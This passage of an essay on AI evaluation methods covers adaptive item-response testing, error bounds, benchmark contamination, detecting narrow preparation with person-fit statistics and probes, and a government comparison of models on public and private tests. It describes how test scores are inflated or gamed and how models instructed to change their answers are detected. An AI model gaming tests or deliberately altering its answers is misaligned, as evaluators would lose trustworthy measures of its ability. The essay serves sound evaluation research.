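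Even within the population, a system with a low error rate can fail completely on some kinds of task. Suppose the population contains 100 equally common kinds of task, and the system fails every task of five kinds but solves all the others. It will solve 50 random items without a mistake 7.7 percent of the time, so a perfect score does not rule out these failures at the 95 percent confidence level. An evaluator who cares about a rare kind of task has to test it separately.

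### Why adaptive items do not give this bound

An adaptive test rarely produces 50 correct answers in a row, because it selects items that the system has about an even chance of solving. Suppose the difficulties in a bank follow a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and every item has a discrimination of a = 1.5 and no guessing. A system with an ability of 1.5 would solve about 84 percent of the bank but only slightly more than half of the items in an adaptive test. The program can convert the ability estimate into an expected percentage for the whole bank, but this assumes that the IRT model and the item values are right for this system.

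That assumption fails if the system has gaps that the model does not predict. Suppose a strong system solves every hard item but, because of a quirk in its training, fails a fifth of the easier half of the bank, or 10 percent of the whole bank. After a few answers, an adaptive test would give it only hard items and might never reveal the gap. Fifty random items would miss the gap only 0.5 percent of the time.

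When each item's chance of selection is known, statisticians can often correct for uneven sampling by giving more weight to items that were unlikely to appear. The correction does not work here, because most items have no chance of appearing once the program's estimate has settled. This is true even if the program chooses at random among the five most informative items, as in the test by Li and colleagues.

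Shieber points out that his own bounds also assume independent random samples. He adds that a judge could in theory make mistakes much rarer by adapting each question to learn as much as possible. This is plausible for a judge who is looking for weaknesses, but the usual adaptive testing program aims to measure ability precisely, assuming that its statistical model holds.

The simplest remedy is to add a separate random sample. Ten random items are too few, since even ten correct answers are consistent with an error rate as high as 26 percent. An evaluator who wants both a precise ability estimate and an upper bound of about 6 percent on the error rate needs roughly 50 random items in addition to the adaptive ones, and that bound applies only to the bank the items were drawn from.

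### Free questioning by human judges

Human judges can ask about things that aren't in any item bank. They can also follow up on an odd answer, and Bradford and Wollowski note that this can expose inconsistencies. Ng (2026), in *How to Test for Artificial General Intelligence*, wants to use this freedom to test whether AI systems can do real work. He argues that developers tune their systems, at least indirectly, to any test set fixed in advance, and that such a set measures only a narrow part of intelligence.

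In the "Turing-AGI Test", the test-taker is either an AI system or a skilled professional, and uses a computer with internet access and ordinary software, including a web browser and a video-call program. A judge designs a task that takes several days and doesn't reveal it in advance. For example, the test-taker might be trained as a call-centre operator and then take calls, with feedback during the work. The AI system passes if it does the work as well as a skilled human.

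Testing a system on an extended piece of work addresses several of the weaknesses described above. The range of possible tasks is much wider than any item bank, and later parts of the work depend on what the system did earlier. The judge is also harder to fool than in conversation, where people are easily impressed. Block describes an early program of about 200 lines that imitated a psychiatrist by picking out key words such as "father" and returning stock questions. The programmer's secretary asked him to leave the room so she could talk to it in private.

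Contests have had similar problems. McDermott criticises the Loebner Prize, an annual competition based on the Turing test, for holding five-minute interviews and asking judges not to probe too sharply. Some contestants filled the time with eccentric characters and long prepared speeches. Ng writes that imitating human typing errors helped programs fool the judges. In a work test, the judge can check whether the callers' problems were solved.

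However, one judge choosing one job gives a sample of one. A system may do well as a call-centre operator because its developer trained it for customer service, an obvious product to sell. The system could then resemble System N, with a whole occupation in place of five kinds of puzzle. Several judges would help, but they might all think of the same familiar office jobs. Because their choices are not a random sample from any defined population, no number of successes gives an error bound of the kind calculated above. Ng's proposal also leaves open how to score the work and how many professionals to compare the system with.

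Who chooses the questions also matters. Shieber gives the example of a demonstration in which the questioner keeps to topics the machine can handle. The transcript looks just like one from an honest test, so readers who did not ask the questions learn little from it. A developer who picks the judge, or publishes only the best of several trials, creates the same problem.

An evaluator could combine free questioning with random sampling. An independent body would publish a long list of occupations, draw some at random after the developer had submitted the system, and let judges design the work within each. If the system succeeded in all of 50 occupations, the evaluator could say with 95 percent confidence that it would fail such a trial in fewer than 6 percent of the occupations on the list. At three days per trial, testing would take 150 days, or less if trials ran in parallel.

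## How training on similar questions inflates the score

The error bound for 50 random items holds however the system learned the answers. An ability estimate is easier to distort, because if developers have prepared a system for the test, the items become easier for that system and the program scores this as higher ability.

### Three kinds of preparation

A developer may have trained the system on the test's own items, on reworded versions of them, or on other questions of the same kind. The first two are called contamination. All three produce differential item functioning by making items easier for this system only, but the drop in difficulty, g, varies from item to item differently in each case.

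If the system has memorised an item and its answer, g is so large that P is close to 1, while g stays at 0 for items it has never seen. Training on a reworded version of an item also lowers the difficulty of just that item, but the drop may be small if the system doesn't recognise the original wording. Practice on the same kind of task lowers the difficulty of all items of that kind by a similar amount, including items written after training ends. System N's developers prepared it in this third way.

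Memorisation can produce uneven results, with the system solving some items far above its level and failing others that are no harder. Practice that makes every item in the bank easier by the same amount doesn't produce this pattern, and it may also teach a real skill. An evaluator who only wants to know how well System N continues number series can rely on its score, which is inflated only as a measure of general capability.

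The systems used for calibration may also have been prepared. *Are Exam Questions Known in Advance?* describes how an item's estimated difficulty and discrimination both fall when some test-takers in the calibration data already know it, because those test-takers answer correctly whatever their ability. *The Benchmark Ceiling* (2026), an analysis of how AI benchmarks lose their value, also treats exposure as lowering an item's discrimination. An adaptive test that selects for high discrimination will tend to avoid such items, which gives it some protection against leaks before calibration, but none against later leaks or leaks that reached only the system being tested.

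### What known items do to an adaptive test

The following arithmetic is illustrative. Suppose a system has a true ability of 0 and already knows the answers to a share k of the items at every difficulty. It always gets those right and answers the rest as the one-parameter model predicts. As with the system trained only on number series, the adaptive estimate settles at the θ where the system gets half its items right:

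k + (1 − k)σ(−θ) = 0.5

The solution is θ = −ln(1 − 2k). On a fixed test whose items all have difficulty 0, the system would get a fraction (1 + k)/2 of them right, so its estimate would be ln((1 + k)/(1 − k)). The last column of the table is for a fixed test with equal numbers of items at difficulties −2, −1, 0, 1 and 2.

| Share of items known (k) | Adaptive test | Fixed test, all items at 0 | Fixed test, items from −2 to 2 |
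|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.22 | 0.20 | 0.29 |
| 0.25 | 0.69 | 0.51 | 0.74 |
| 0.40 | 1.61 | 0.85 | 1.21 |
| 0.50 | top of the bank | 1.10 | 1.55 |

On the fixed test with all items at 0, the system would have solved half of the known items anyway, so each one adds half a correct answer on average. In the adaptive test, extra correct answers raise the estimate, so the test selects harder items. At a difficulty of 1.61, the system would solve only one item in six without help, so each known item adds five sixths of a correct answer on average. Only the unknown items can lower the estimate. At k = 0.5, there are too few of them to do so even if the system fails them all, and the estimate climbs until the test ends or the bank runs out of harder items.

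When only a few items have leaked, the adaptive test inflates the score slightly less than the fixed test with varied items. Many items on the fixed test are far from the system's ability and provide little information about it, so a few extra correct answers raise the score more. The adaptive test becomes more inflated than the fixed test when the system knows roughly 30 percent of the items.

The standard error does not reflect the inflation. After 45 items it would still be about 0.3, so at k = 0.4 the estimate would settle more than five standard errors above the true ability.

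The result also depends on which items leak. *The Benchmark Ceiling* argues that easy items are more likely to appear word for word in training data, because hard ones come from specialists and circulate less. Suppose the system has memorized the answer to every item with difficulty −1 or below and no others. Its estimate on the fixed test with varied items rises to 0.46, because it has memorized the answers to 40 percent of that test's items. The adaptive estimate stays at about 0, because the program rarely gives this system items that easy.

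Ordinary errors in item values seem to matter less. *The (non)impact of misfitting items in computerized adaptive testing* (2022) simulated tests in which up to 30 percent of the items did not fit the test's statistical model, and found only small biases in the ability estimates. But these errors can raise or lower an estimate, unlike a known item, which can only raise it.

### Why a few leaks can matter greatly

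In these formulas, k is the share of known items in the test the system takes, which can be much larger than their share of the bank. If 50 items have leaked from a bank of 1,000, a random 40-item test would contain two of them on average. But an adaptive test of the same length might include 20 if the leaked items are among the most informative at the system's level, which would make k = 0.5.

An item's exposure rate is the share of test-takers who receive it. Simulations in *A multidimensional Elo method for online item calibration* show that adaptive selection makes these rates uneven. The 180 items came up about 200 times each on average. Under random selection, the standard deviation of those counts was about 4 percent of the average. Under fully adaptive selection it rose to between 40 and 44 percent in one of the two test designs, and between 12 and 16 percent of the items came up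 too rarely.

Exams for people leak mainly when early test-takers remember the questions and tell later ones what to expect. *A New Method of Controlling Item Exposure in Computerized Adaptive Testing* (Stocking and Lewis, 1995) points out that when paper tests are given on a few fixed dates, test-makers decide in advance how often to reuse a set of questions. An adaptive test offered all year round draws on the same items repeatedly.

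### The adaptive GRE and Kaplan

The Graduate Record Examination (GRE) is an admission test for graduate schools. In November 1993 its maker, the Educational Testing Service (ETS), introduced an adaptive version about half as long as the paper one. According to Motz (1997), the judge in the later lawsuit *Educ. Testing Serv. v. Stanley H. Kaplan, Educ. Ctr., Ltd*, ETS told a New York State Senate committee in May 1994 that it used many pools of questions at once. But it used only one pool until October 1994, when it began using a second.

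Kaplan, a test-preparation company, suspected that the same questions kept reappearing on the test. Between late October and early December 1994, 18 of its employees took the test, and Kaplan compiled a list of about 200 questions from what they remembered. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Electronic Grad School Test Challenged* (1994), Kaplan told ETS that this was 70 to 80 percent of the questions on the test. If both figures are right, the pool contained fewer than 300 questions.

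ETS suspended the adaptive test for the last week of December and offered it less often for much of 1995. It also began to rotate its question pools, sped up work on new ones, and sued Kaplan for copyright infringement. Viadero (1998) reports that Kaplan settled for $150,000 and agreed not to memorise and reproduce ETS questions again.

The case shows how easily a pool could leak, but it does not show that anyone cheated. ETS's president said at the time that there was no evidence of compromised results, and Motz thought a court could find that Kaplan had exaggerated how easy the exercise was. But *ETS and Test Cheating*, by FairTest, a group that campaigns against the misuse of tests, quotes the president's later testimony that one or two people with good memories could have given a later test-taker a substantial advantage. The Daily Pennsylvanian's *ETS postpones changes to GRE format until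 1999* (1995) reports an estimate, which ETS rejected, that someone who took the test twice within six months would know half the questions. In the example above, when a test-taker knows half the questions, only the size of the bank or the length of the test limits the inflation.

### How test-makers limit exposure

The widely used Sympson-Hetter method caps the share of test-takers who see each item. *Compromised Item Detection for Computerized Adaptive Testing* gives a cap of 20 percent as an example. When the program selects a popular item, a random draw decides whether the test-taker receives it or the program moves on to the next most informative one. This makes each test slightly less efficient.

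With a 20 percent cap, a 40-item test needs a pool of at least 200 items, and two test-takers share at most 20 percent of their items on average. If one of them remembered every item and told the other, k would be 0.2, which would raise the second person's estimate by about 0.5 in the example above. But the cap applies across all test-takers, so two people of similar ability, who receive similar items, may share many more than 20 percent. So could two leading AI systems.

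A cap also does little against an organised group. If a bank has 200 items and each goes to a random 20 percent of test-takers, 18 people will together see 1 − 0.8^18, or 98 percent, of the bank. With 2,000 items, each exposure rate falls to 2 percent, but the group still sees 30 percent of the bank. Someone who learned all of those items would gain about 0.94. Wainer (2000), in *Rescuing Computerized Testing by Breaking Zipf's Law*, found that with the controls then in use, a steady increase in security required an exponential increase in bank size, which no test-maker could afford.

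Small leaks are tolerable. In *Simulating the Use of Disclosed Items in Computerized Adaptive Testing*, Stocking, Ward and Potenza (1997) studied whether ETS could reuse questions it had already published. They assumed that test-takers would always answer the published questions correctly, as in the example above, and found some designs in which the effect on scores was negligible. This fits the formula, which gives a rise of only 0.11 if 5 percent of a test's questions are known.

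Exposure caps cannot protect a public bank of AI test items, since a developer can copy the whole bank without running the test. They could help protect a private bank, because when an evaluator tests a model on its developer's servers, the developer receives every item in the test and could keep them.

### Measuring the effect in AI systems

An AI system may have seen an item in training without having learned its answer, so the share of contaminated items can be much larger than k. In *On The Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models* (2025), researchers trained one copy of a small language model on 15,000 ordinary examples and another on 10,000 ordinary examples plus three repetitions of six complete benchmarks. The first copy averaged 42.5 percent on those benchmarks and the second 53.3 percent. This 10.8-point difference is more than half of the improvement that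 came from training on 1.2 million ordinary examples. The second copy still failed almost half of the items after seeing each one three times.

In that experiment, training on the benchmarks may also have taught the model some mathematics and science. *LeakScale* (Singh, 2026) removed this possibility by using 2,048 small database and programming tasks whose answers a model could not work out. Each task offered four possible values for one setting, and only a private list showed which was right. For each of two models and each type of task, Singh trained one copy of the model on half of the answers and a second copy on the other half, then compared the two copies on the same tasks.

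Copies that had not seen an answer chose correctly about 25 percent of the time, as expected from guessing. Copies that had seen it scored 3.2 to 10.7 percentage points higher. The gain was 3.2 to 10.3 points when Singh reworded the tasks and 2.8 to 5.6 points when he changed their structure. Since the copies chose at random when they had not learned an answer, the gains on the original items imply that they had learned between 4 and 14 percent of the answers, although each had appeared 64 times in training. The gains depend on the models and training settings, so evaluators can't use them to correct other scores. The experiment does show that exposure to the answers alone can raise a score, even after someone rewords the test.

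Evidence from existing benchmarks is harder to interpret. For *BenchMarker*, Balepur, Rajasekaran and colleagues (2026) searched the web for the items of 12 multiple-choice benchmarks. They found 47 percent of the items in TruthfulQA, one of the benchmarks that Li and colleagues turned into an adaptive test. If a system had memorised 47 percent of the items at every difficulty, its estimate would be 2.8 points too high according to the formula. The real effect is presumably much smaller, because an item that is online may not have been in the training data, let alone memorised. Models did tend to score higher on the items found online, but those items may also have been easier.

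### Gains on items the system has not seen

In *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) compared exact and reworded items and checked how far the gains spread. They trained Olmo 3, a model whose training data is public, on half of a benchmark, using worked solutions from a stronger model. They then tested it on both halves and on a related benchmark. The table gives the percentage of correct answers. The MuSR benchmark requires reasoning about short stories, and the MBPP benchmark consists of simple programming problems.

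| Benchmark | Trained on | Before training | Half used in training | Other half | Related benchmark, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MuSR | exact items | 66 | 88 | 87 | 28, 28 |
| MuSR | reworded items | 66 | 86–88 | 86–88 | 28, 28–30 |
| MBPP | exact items | 46 | 63 | 49 | 55, 49 |
| MBPP | reworded items | 46 | 55 | 54 | 55, 67 |

The model improved as much on MuSR items it had not seen as on those it had trained on. Training on particular items had made it better at that kind of task, but it showed no sign of improvement on the related benchmark. An evaluator who had kept half of MuSR secret would have found that the model scored 87 percent on that half too, and might have concluded that the score was sound. If all the items were equally difficult, the rise from 66 to 87 percent would be equivalent to every item becoming about 1.3 points easier.

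The pattern was less clear on the other benchmarks. Training on exact MBPP items mainly raised the score on those same items, while training on reworded ones also raised the score on the related benchmark, so the model had apparently learned something more widely useful. On ZebraLogic, a set of logic puzzles, exact items helped but reworded ones hardly did, and one version lowered the score. Even the MuSR result is weak evidence that the gain was narrow, because Olmo 3 scored close to chance on the related benchmark, where a real improvement might not have shown up.

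Reworded items are common in ordinary training data. Spiesberger and colleagues searched Olmo 3's data for examples that would teach a model to solve a particular test item. They found at least one for every MBPP item and for 76 percent of the problems from CodeForces, a programming contest site. Easier CodeForces problems were more likely to have one, which supports the view that easy items leak more often. Even combined, filters that developers use to remove test items from training data caught only 11 percent of the CodeForces matches and less than 1 percent of the MBPP matches.

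To test the effect of a realistic amount of similar training data, Spiesberger and colleagues put four reworded versions of each of 125 MuSR items into a set of 10,000 training examples. After ten passes through the data, three models scored between 9.9 and 11.4 percentage points higher on the other half of MuSR than copies trained without the reworded items. For Olmo 3, part of that difference arose because the copy without the reworded items got worse during training.

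Training can also teach a system to exploit weaknesses in the questions. In *What does your benchmark actually measure?*, the blogger shash42 notes that a program can answer at least half the questions in one image benchmark without seeing the images. He suggests that benchmark designers imagine a model trained on similar questions until it scores 90 percent, and ask what it still couldn't do.

### DeepSeek V4 Pro on public and private tests

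A large gap between a model's scores on public and private benchmarks may be a sign that it was prepared for the public ones. CAISI (2026), the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, published an evaluation of the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro in May. It estimated ability with the one-parameter model but did not choose items adaptively. The table compares V4 with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's smaller GPT-5.4 mini on some of the evaluation's nine benchmarks.

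| Benchmark | Type of task | Public? | V4 Pro | Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.4 mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA-Diamond | science questions | yes | 90% | 91% | 87% |
| FrontierScience | science problems | yes | 74% | 72% | 74% |
| SWE-Bench Verified | fixing software | yes | 74% | 79% | 73% |
| CTF-Archive-Diamond | computer security | yes | 32% | 46% | 32% |
| PortBench | translating programs into another language | no | 44% | 60% | 41% |

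V4 nearly matched Opus 4.6 on the public GPQA-Diamond but was 16 points behind on the non-public PortBench. An evaluator would expect this result if V4's developers had prepared it more thoroughly for public tests. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found a similar pattern in another Chinese model, which scored 91 percent on GPQA-Diamond and 42 percent on PortBench.

The two benchmarks also differ in the type of task. GPQA-Diamond consists of multiple-choice questions, while PortBench requires a model to write and test software over many steps. V4 was also 14 points behind on CTF-Archive-Diamond, whose tasks are public and take many steps. A weakness in long tasks would explain both gaps, even if V4 had no special preparation.

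GPQA-Diamond may also be too easy to separate these models. V4's score there is close to the maximum and has a standard error of about 2 points. GPT-5.4 mini has almost the same profile as V4, with 87 percent on GPQA-Diamond and 41 percent on PortBench. Unless OpenAI's model had similar preparation, this suggests the gap is normal for a model of V4's overall level. V4's PortBench score has a standard error of 5.4 points, and if Opus 4.6's is about 4, the true gap between them on that test could be anywhere from 3 to 29 points.

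The choice of tests also matters. DeepSeek's own report, in which V4 looks about as capable as Opus 4.6, uses benchmarks that DeepSeek selected. A developer can make a model look better by reporting the tests on which it does well, without training it for any of them. CAISI committed to its benchmarks in advance, so it could not choose them for their results. But it built PortBench itself and set the software and computing budget the models used. Different tasks or settings might have narrowed the gap. To separate preparation from these other explanations, an evaluator would need public and private items of the same type and difficulty.

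## Detecting narrow preparation from the pattern of answers

An evaluator who has no private items for comparison can still look at which items a system got right. A system that fails easy items and solves hard ones has probably not earned its score in the usual way. Psychometricians use person-fit statistics to measure how improbable a pattern of answers is. In exams for people, an improbable pattern can be a sign of cheating, careless answering or random guessing.

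### How the l_z statistic works

One of the most popular person-fit statistics, l_z, starts from the same likelihood that the program uses to estimate ability. Its logarithm is

l = Σ [u ln P + (1 − u) ln(1 − P)]

where u is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and P is the chance of success at the estimated ability. The statistic subtracts the value of l that the model predicts on average, E, and divides by the standard deviation:

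l_z = (l − E) / √V

E = Σ [P ln P + (1 − P) ln(1 − P)]

V = Σ P(1 − P)[ln(P/(1 − P))]²

Values around 0 are normal, and large negative values mean that the answers fit the model badly.

Suppose a fixed test has five items of difficulty −2.2 and five of difficulty 2.2, all with a = 1 and no guessing. Two systems each solve five items, so both have an estimated ability of 0. At that ability, the chance of success is 0.9 on an easy item and 0.1 on a hard one, which gives E = −3.25 and √V = 2.08. The first system solves all the easy items and fails all the hard ones, so l = 10 ln 0.9 = −1.05 and l_z = 1.05. The second fails two easy items and solves two hard ones. Four of its ten answers are improbable, so l = 6 ln 0.9 + 4 ln 0.1 = −9.84 and l_z = −3.16.

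A system with an ability of 0 would give four or more improbable answers to these ten items 1.3 percent of the time, but if l_z followed a bell curve, a value that low would occur by chance less than 0.1 percent of the time. According to *Efficient corrections for standardized person fit statistics*, the bell curve is inaccurate whenever the test is short and the ability is only an estimate. Evaluators therefore get a better cutoff from simulation, or from the results of systems they have no reason to suspect.

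In *On the Performance of the lZ Person-Fit Statistic*, Armstrong, Stoumbos and colleagues (2007) simulated a fixed test of 121 items and marked 24 randomly chosen items correct, whatever the test-taker had answered. The table shows how often the l_z statistic detected this, with a cutoff meant to give a false-alarm rate of 5 percent.

| True ability | Difficulties from −2.7 to 2.7 | Difficulties from −2.7 to 0 | Difficulties from −2.7 to −1 |
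|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | 94% | 43% | 8% |
| −1 | 75% | 5% | 0% |
| 0 | 42% | 0% | 0% |

Detection was good only when weak test-takers took a test with a wide range of difficulty. The narrower tests were also easier, so there were fewer wrong answers to change, which explains part of the decline. But several of the detection rates were below 5 percent, the rate at which l_z was supposed to flag honest answers.

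### Why adaptive tests hide the pattern

An adaptive test has a narrow range of difficulty by design. In the two-parameter model, ln(P/(1 − P)) equals a(θ − b), so each item's contribution to V is

a² P(1 − P)(θ − b)² = I(θ − b)²

where I is the item's Fisher information. An item whose difficulty equals the test-taker's ability therefore provides the most information about ability and none about fit. At P = 0.5, a correct answer and a wrong one are equally probable, so neither can be surprising.

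| Chance of a correct answer | Information about ability, as a share of the maximum | Contribution to V |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 100% | 0 |
| 0.6 | 96% | 0.04 |
| 0.7 | 84% | 0.15 |
| 0.8 | 64% | 0.31 |
| 0.9 | 36% | 0.43 |

Guessing changes this slightly. With c = 0.25, the most informative items have a success rate of about 0.68 and contribute 0.13 each.

For example, the adaptive estimate for the system with a true ability of 0 that knew 40 percent of the items settled at 1.61. At that estimate, it should solve half the items it is given, and it does. Apart from a few badly matched items at the start, its answers contribute nothing to l_z. On a fixed 40-item test with eight items at each of the difficulties −2, −1, 0, 1 and 2, the same system's estimate would be 1.21 and its l_z would average about −1.2, still above the usual 5 percent cutoff of about −1.6. With 160 items spread the same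 way, the average would fall to −2.3. Short fixed tests are therefore also poor at detecting known items.

Some statistics were designed for adaptive tests. *Detection of Person Misfit in Computerized Adaptive Tests with Polytomous Items* (van Krimpen-Stoop and Meijer, 2000) describes a running sum, called CUSUM, that adds up the differences between actual and expected scores and resets to zero whenever it would become negative. A long run of unexpected successes pushes the sum over a limit, even if the predicted chance of success on every item is 0.5. A second sum tracks unexpected failures. *CUSUM-based person-fit statistics for adaptive testing* (van Krimpen-Stoop, 2001) reports that such sums detected misfit better than other statistics did. They work best when the system's performance changes during the test. They are less useful when known items are scattered among unknown ones, because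 the system's successes and failures then alternate much as an unprepared system's would once the ability estimate has settled.

### Adding items that are too easy or too hard

The simplest remedy is to include some items that the program would normally skip. Walker and Engelhard (2016), in *Using Person Fit and Person Response Functions*, simulated a 40-item adaptive test that opened with items of difficulty −2, 0 and 2. They computed Outfit, the average of (u − P)²/(P(1 − P)) over the items. At P = 0.5 each term is 1 whether the answer is right or wrong, so Outfit has the same weakness as l_z. The test-takers it flagged typically had a surprising answer on a very easy or very hard item and irregular answers near their own level. But every simulated test-taker answered according to the model, so the 4.6 percent whom Outfit flagged were false alarms, and the study does not measure how well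 Outfit detects preparation.

Including some very easy or very hard items makes the test moderately longer. With a = 1, a test made up only of matched items needs 45 of them for a standard error of 0.3. An item with a success rate of 0.9 or 0.1 provides 36 percent as much information as a matched item, so a test with ten such items needs 51 items in all to reach the same standard error.

Ten such items would expose the system in the example fairly often. Suppose five are 2.2 points easier than its estimated ability of 1.61, five are 2.2 points harder, and the system has been prepared for 40 percent of these items too. It would give about three improbable answers on average, compared with one for a system without narrow preparation. An evaluator who flagged every system with three or more improbable answers would catch it 66 percent of the time and wrongly flag 7 percent of systems without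 narrow preparation.

Ten new items at a difficulty of 1.61 would work better. An honest system would solve two or fewer of them only 5 percent of the time, while this one would do so 78 percent of the time, because it solves only one in six without help. But the evaluator has to test the new items on other systems first to learn how hard they are, which risks a leak.

### A test on 192 language models

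The safety study by Rivera and colleagues covered 192 models and eight benchmarks, but its person-fit experiment used only one, a 196-item benchmark of harmful requests. The researchers instructed models to change how they answered, either throughout the test or only on some items. They then flagged any run whose person-fit statistic, l_z, fell within the lowest 10 percent of values for 171 ordinary models, which fixed the false-positive rate at 10 percent.

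Depending on the instructions, the l_z statistic detected 80 to 100 percent of the runs in which a model had altered only some of its answers. It detected 35 percent when the change applied to the whole test. Whole-test changes raised estimated ability by a median of 1.69 points, compared with 0.24 to 0.35 for selective changes, so l_z was worst at detecting the changes that distorted the score most.

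Comparing the new ability estimate with an earlier one for the same model detected 84 percent of the uniform changes. This check is useful when a model is supposed to be unchanged, but not for a newly trained system, whose ability is expected to have risen.

This is the best evidence so far that person-fit statistics work on language models, but the study did not test narrow training. Its models followed instructions and had no special preparation for the items, and Rivera and colleagues note that their results do not cover a model trained to avoid detection. The test was also several times longer than a short adaptive one.

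A 10 percent false-positive rate is high for an accusation of memorising test items. If one system in 20 had memorised some of the items and the method caught 90 percent of those systems, about two thirds of the flagged systems would have memorised none. Outside evaluators also need a system's answers to individual items, and *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* (2026) points out that most benchmark results include only total scores.

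### Comparing known items with new ones

A more direct method is to compare a system's score on items it may have seen with its score on new ones. The comparison is fair only if the two sets are equally hard. *Excess Separability* (Braun, 2026) sets a strict standard, under which someone who reads only an item's text should be unable to tell which set it came from. Braun cites GSM1k as an approximate example. Its new school mathematics problems were commissioned to match those in GSM8K in the share of people who solve them, the number of steps and the size of the answers.

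Balepur and colleagues compared models' scores on benchmark items they had found online with scores on the rest, without matching the two groups for difficulty. On MMLU, ten models averaged 85 percent on the items found online and 75 percent on the rest, but on eight of the 12 benchmarks the models did worse on the items found online, by one to five points. Memorisation could explain the gap on MMLU, but differences in difficulty could explain the results in both directions. The search method also agreed with human checkers only 71 percent of the time, so each group contained items that belonged in the other. Removing the items found online left the ranking of the ten models unchanged, so either exposure had little effect on the scores or it helped all ten about equally.

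Short tests make the comparison imprecise. Suppose a system scores 90 percent on known items and 84 percent on matched new ones. With 1,000 items in each set, the standard error of the difference is 1.5 points, so the 6-point gap is clear. With 40 items in each, the standard error is 7.5 points, larger than the gap itself. Two adaptive tests with a standard error of 0.3 each can reliably detect a gap in ability only if it exceeds about 0.8, so they could miss the 0.7 gain in the earlier example, where the system knew a quarter of the items.

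### Rewording the items

Rewording an item takes less work than writing a new one of the same difficulty. If a system has memorised only the original wording, its score should fall on the reworded version. However, the advantage from memorising often carries over. In Singh's experiment, model copies that had been exposed to the answers gained almost as much on reworded tasks as on the original ones, so an evaluator would have found almost no drop after rewording, even though the scores were inflated.

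Scores can also drop without narrow preparation, because rewording can damage an item. When Balepur and colleagues asked three language models to repair badly written TruthfulQA items, the models introduced new faults into 56 to 68 percent of them. Ten models averaged 79 percent on MMLU but 63 percent on a revised version with additional wrong options. By the researchers' automated count, the share of items with a correct option marked wrong rose from 10 to 22 percent in the revision, so some of the lost points may reflect bad questions. An evaluator can check for this by giving both versions to people, or to older models trained before the original items were published.

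### Looking inside the model

Evaluators with access to a model's internal workings can look for signs of memorisation in its activations, the numbers that each layer produces as the model processes a text. They can train a simple classifier, called a probe, to tell test items from comparison items using only these activations. If the probe succeeds, the model may be treating the test items as familiar.

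The probe can also succeed because the two sets of text differ. Braun discusses an earlier probe that scored 69.8 at recognising Wikipedia texts from a model's training data, on a scale where 50 is chance and 100 is perfect. The best competing method scored 65.5. But the texts from the training data were older than the others, and a classifier with no access to the model can do well on this collection from differences in topic and style. The same probe scored lower on models that researchers had deliberately trained on test items, with comparison items from the same dataset. It scored 54.0 when the items had appeared once in training and 51.9 when they had appeared twice.

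Braun tries to subtract whatever the probe could learn from the wording, and reads the activations before the model is given the answer. A probe that reads them afterwards may only detect that the model can answer correctly, which could reflect ability as easily as memorisation.

Braun's method found no contamination in any of the models he tested, including those deliberately trained on test items. One result seemed significant, with a p-value of 0.0075, but this rose to 0.0745 when he allowed for the uncertainty in his correction. He concludes that it is still unclear whether models carry any detectable sign of familiarity. A negative result from such a probe is therefore no reason to trust a score, at least when the items appeared only a few times in training.

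### A system prepared evenly across the bank

All these methods depend on uneven performance within the test, between easy and hard items, known and new items, or original and reworded ones, and System N shows none. If practice made every item in the bank easier by the same amount, System N answers just as an ordinary system of higher ability would, so its l_z will average about 0 and its running sums will stay within their limits. New items of the same five kinds won't reveal the practice either, just as the model trained on half of MuSR did equally well on the other half. A probe for memorised items would detect nothing, because System N never saw any. Better statistics can't solve this, since the answers of Systems B and N to the bank follow the same probabilities.

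The two systems differ only on items outside System N's preparation. Suppose both take 20 items of other kinds, each with a difficulty of 0.75 and a = 1. If System B's ability on these items is 1.5 and System N's is 0, System B would solve about 14 and System N about 6.

That gap would not prove special preparation, because ordinary systems are uneven too. Epoch AI found a median correlation of 0.68 between benchmarks in different categories. If ability inside the bank and ability outside it are correlated to the same degree, about 8 percent of ordinary systems that score 1.5 on the bank would have an ability of 0 or less outside it. The cause of the gap does not matter for the transfer claim, because either way a system that solves 6 of the 20 is less capable on those tasks than its score of 1.5 suggests.

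## Questions a system cannot have practised

Twenty items of other kinds separate System B from System N only if System N's developers have not prepared it for those kinds too. Evaluators can make such preparation harder by keeping the item bank private, replacing its items regularly, or generating new items for every test. In each case, they need to know how hard a new item is before any system has answered it, because an adaptive test needs each item's difficulty to choose and score it.

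### Private banks

A private bank stops developers from training on its items or on reworded copies of them, but they can still train on the same kinds of item. A few published examples may be enough to tell them what those kinds are. The bank also becomes less useful over time, because every test on a developer's own servers exposes some of its items, and because the items become too easy as systems improve.

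An evaluator can calibrate new private items without leaking them by running models with public weights on its own computers. But if those models are all weaker than the system being tested, the hardest items will have no useful difficulty estimate. Makers of exams for people often mix new, unscored items into live tests, but doing this with AI systems would expose the items before they counted.

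The main drawback of secrecy is that outsiders cannot check the test. Researchers found faulty answer keys in public benchmarks because anyone can read the questions, while users of a private test have to trust the evaluator.

### Regularly replaced items

Replacing a test's items protects against anything a developer did before the new items existed. A model whose training ended in June cannot have memorised a question written in July. The protection lasts only until later models train on the published items. *Artificiality's First Exam* (Hernández-Orallo, 2026) describes the usual cycle: systems saturate a benchmark, its replacement leaks into training data, and eventually nobody can write and check items that are hard enough.

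Scores from different batches are comparable only if something links them. The standard link is a set of old items that systems answer along with the new ones, but the old items may already have leaked. Suppose practice has made them 0.8 points easier for the models used to calibrate the new batch. Those models will seem 0.8 points more able than they are, so the new items will seem 0.8 points harder than they are. A later system that has practised neither batch will then score 0.8 points too high on the new batch.

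Evaluators can compare the difficulty of different batches of questions better for AI systems than for people, because they can save a set of older models and have the same models answer every batch. The models learn nothing between batches, and none can have trained on questions written after its release. This works until the new questions become too hard for all of them.

### A generator can become training material

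Generating items with a program protects best against memorisation, because a system that remembered every item from earlier tests would rarely see one of them again.

But developers can also run a public generator to get as many practice questions as they want, complete with answers. If it calculates difficulty, they can arrange the questions from easy to hard. Keeping the program secret helps only for a while, because someone who has seen fifty of its items may be able to write a similar program. The next test will then contain new items of a familiar kind, and the MuSR experiment showed that a good score on such items is little evidence of breadth.

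### Rating an item from its text

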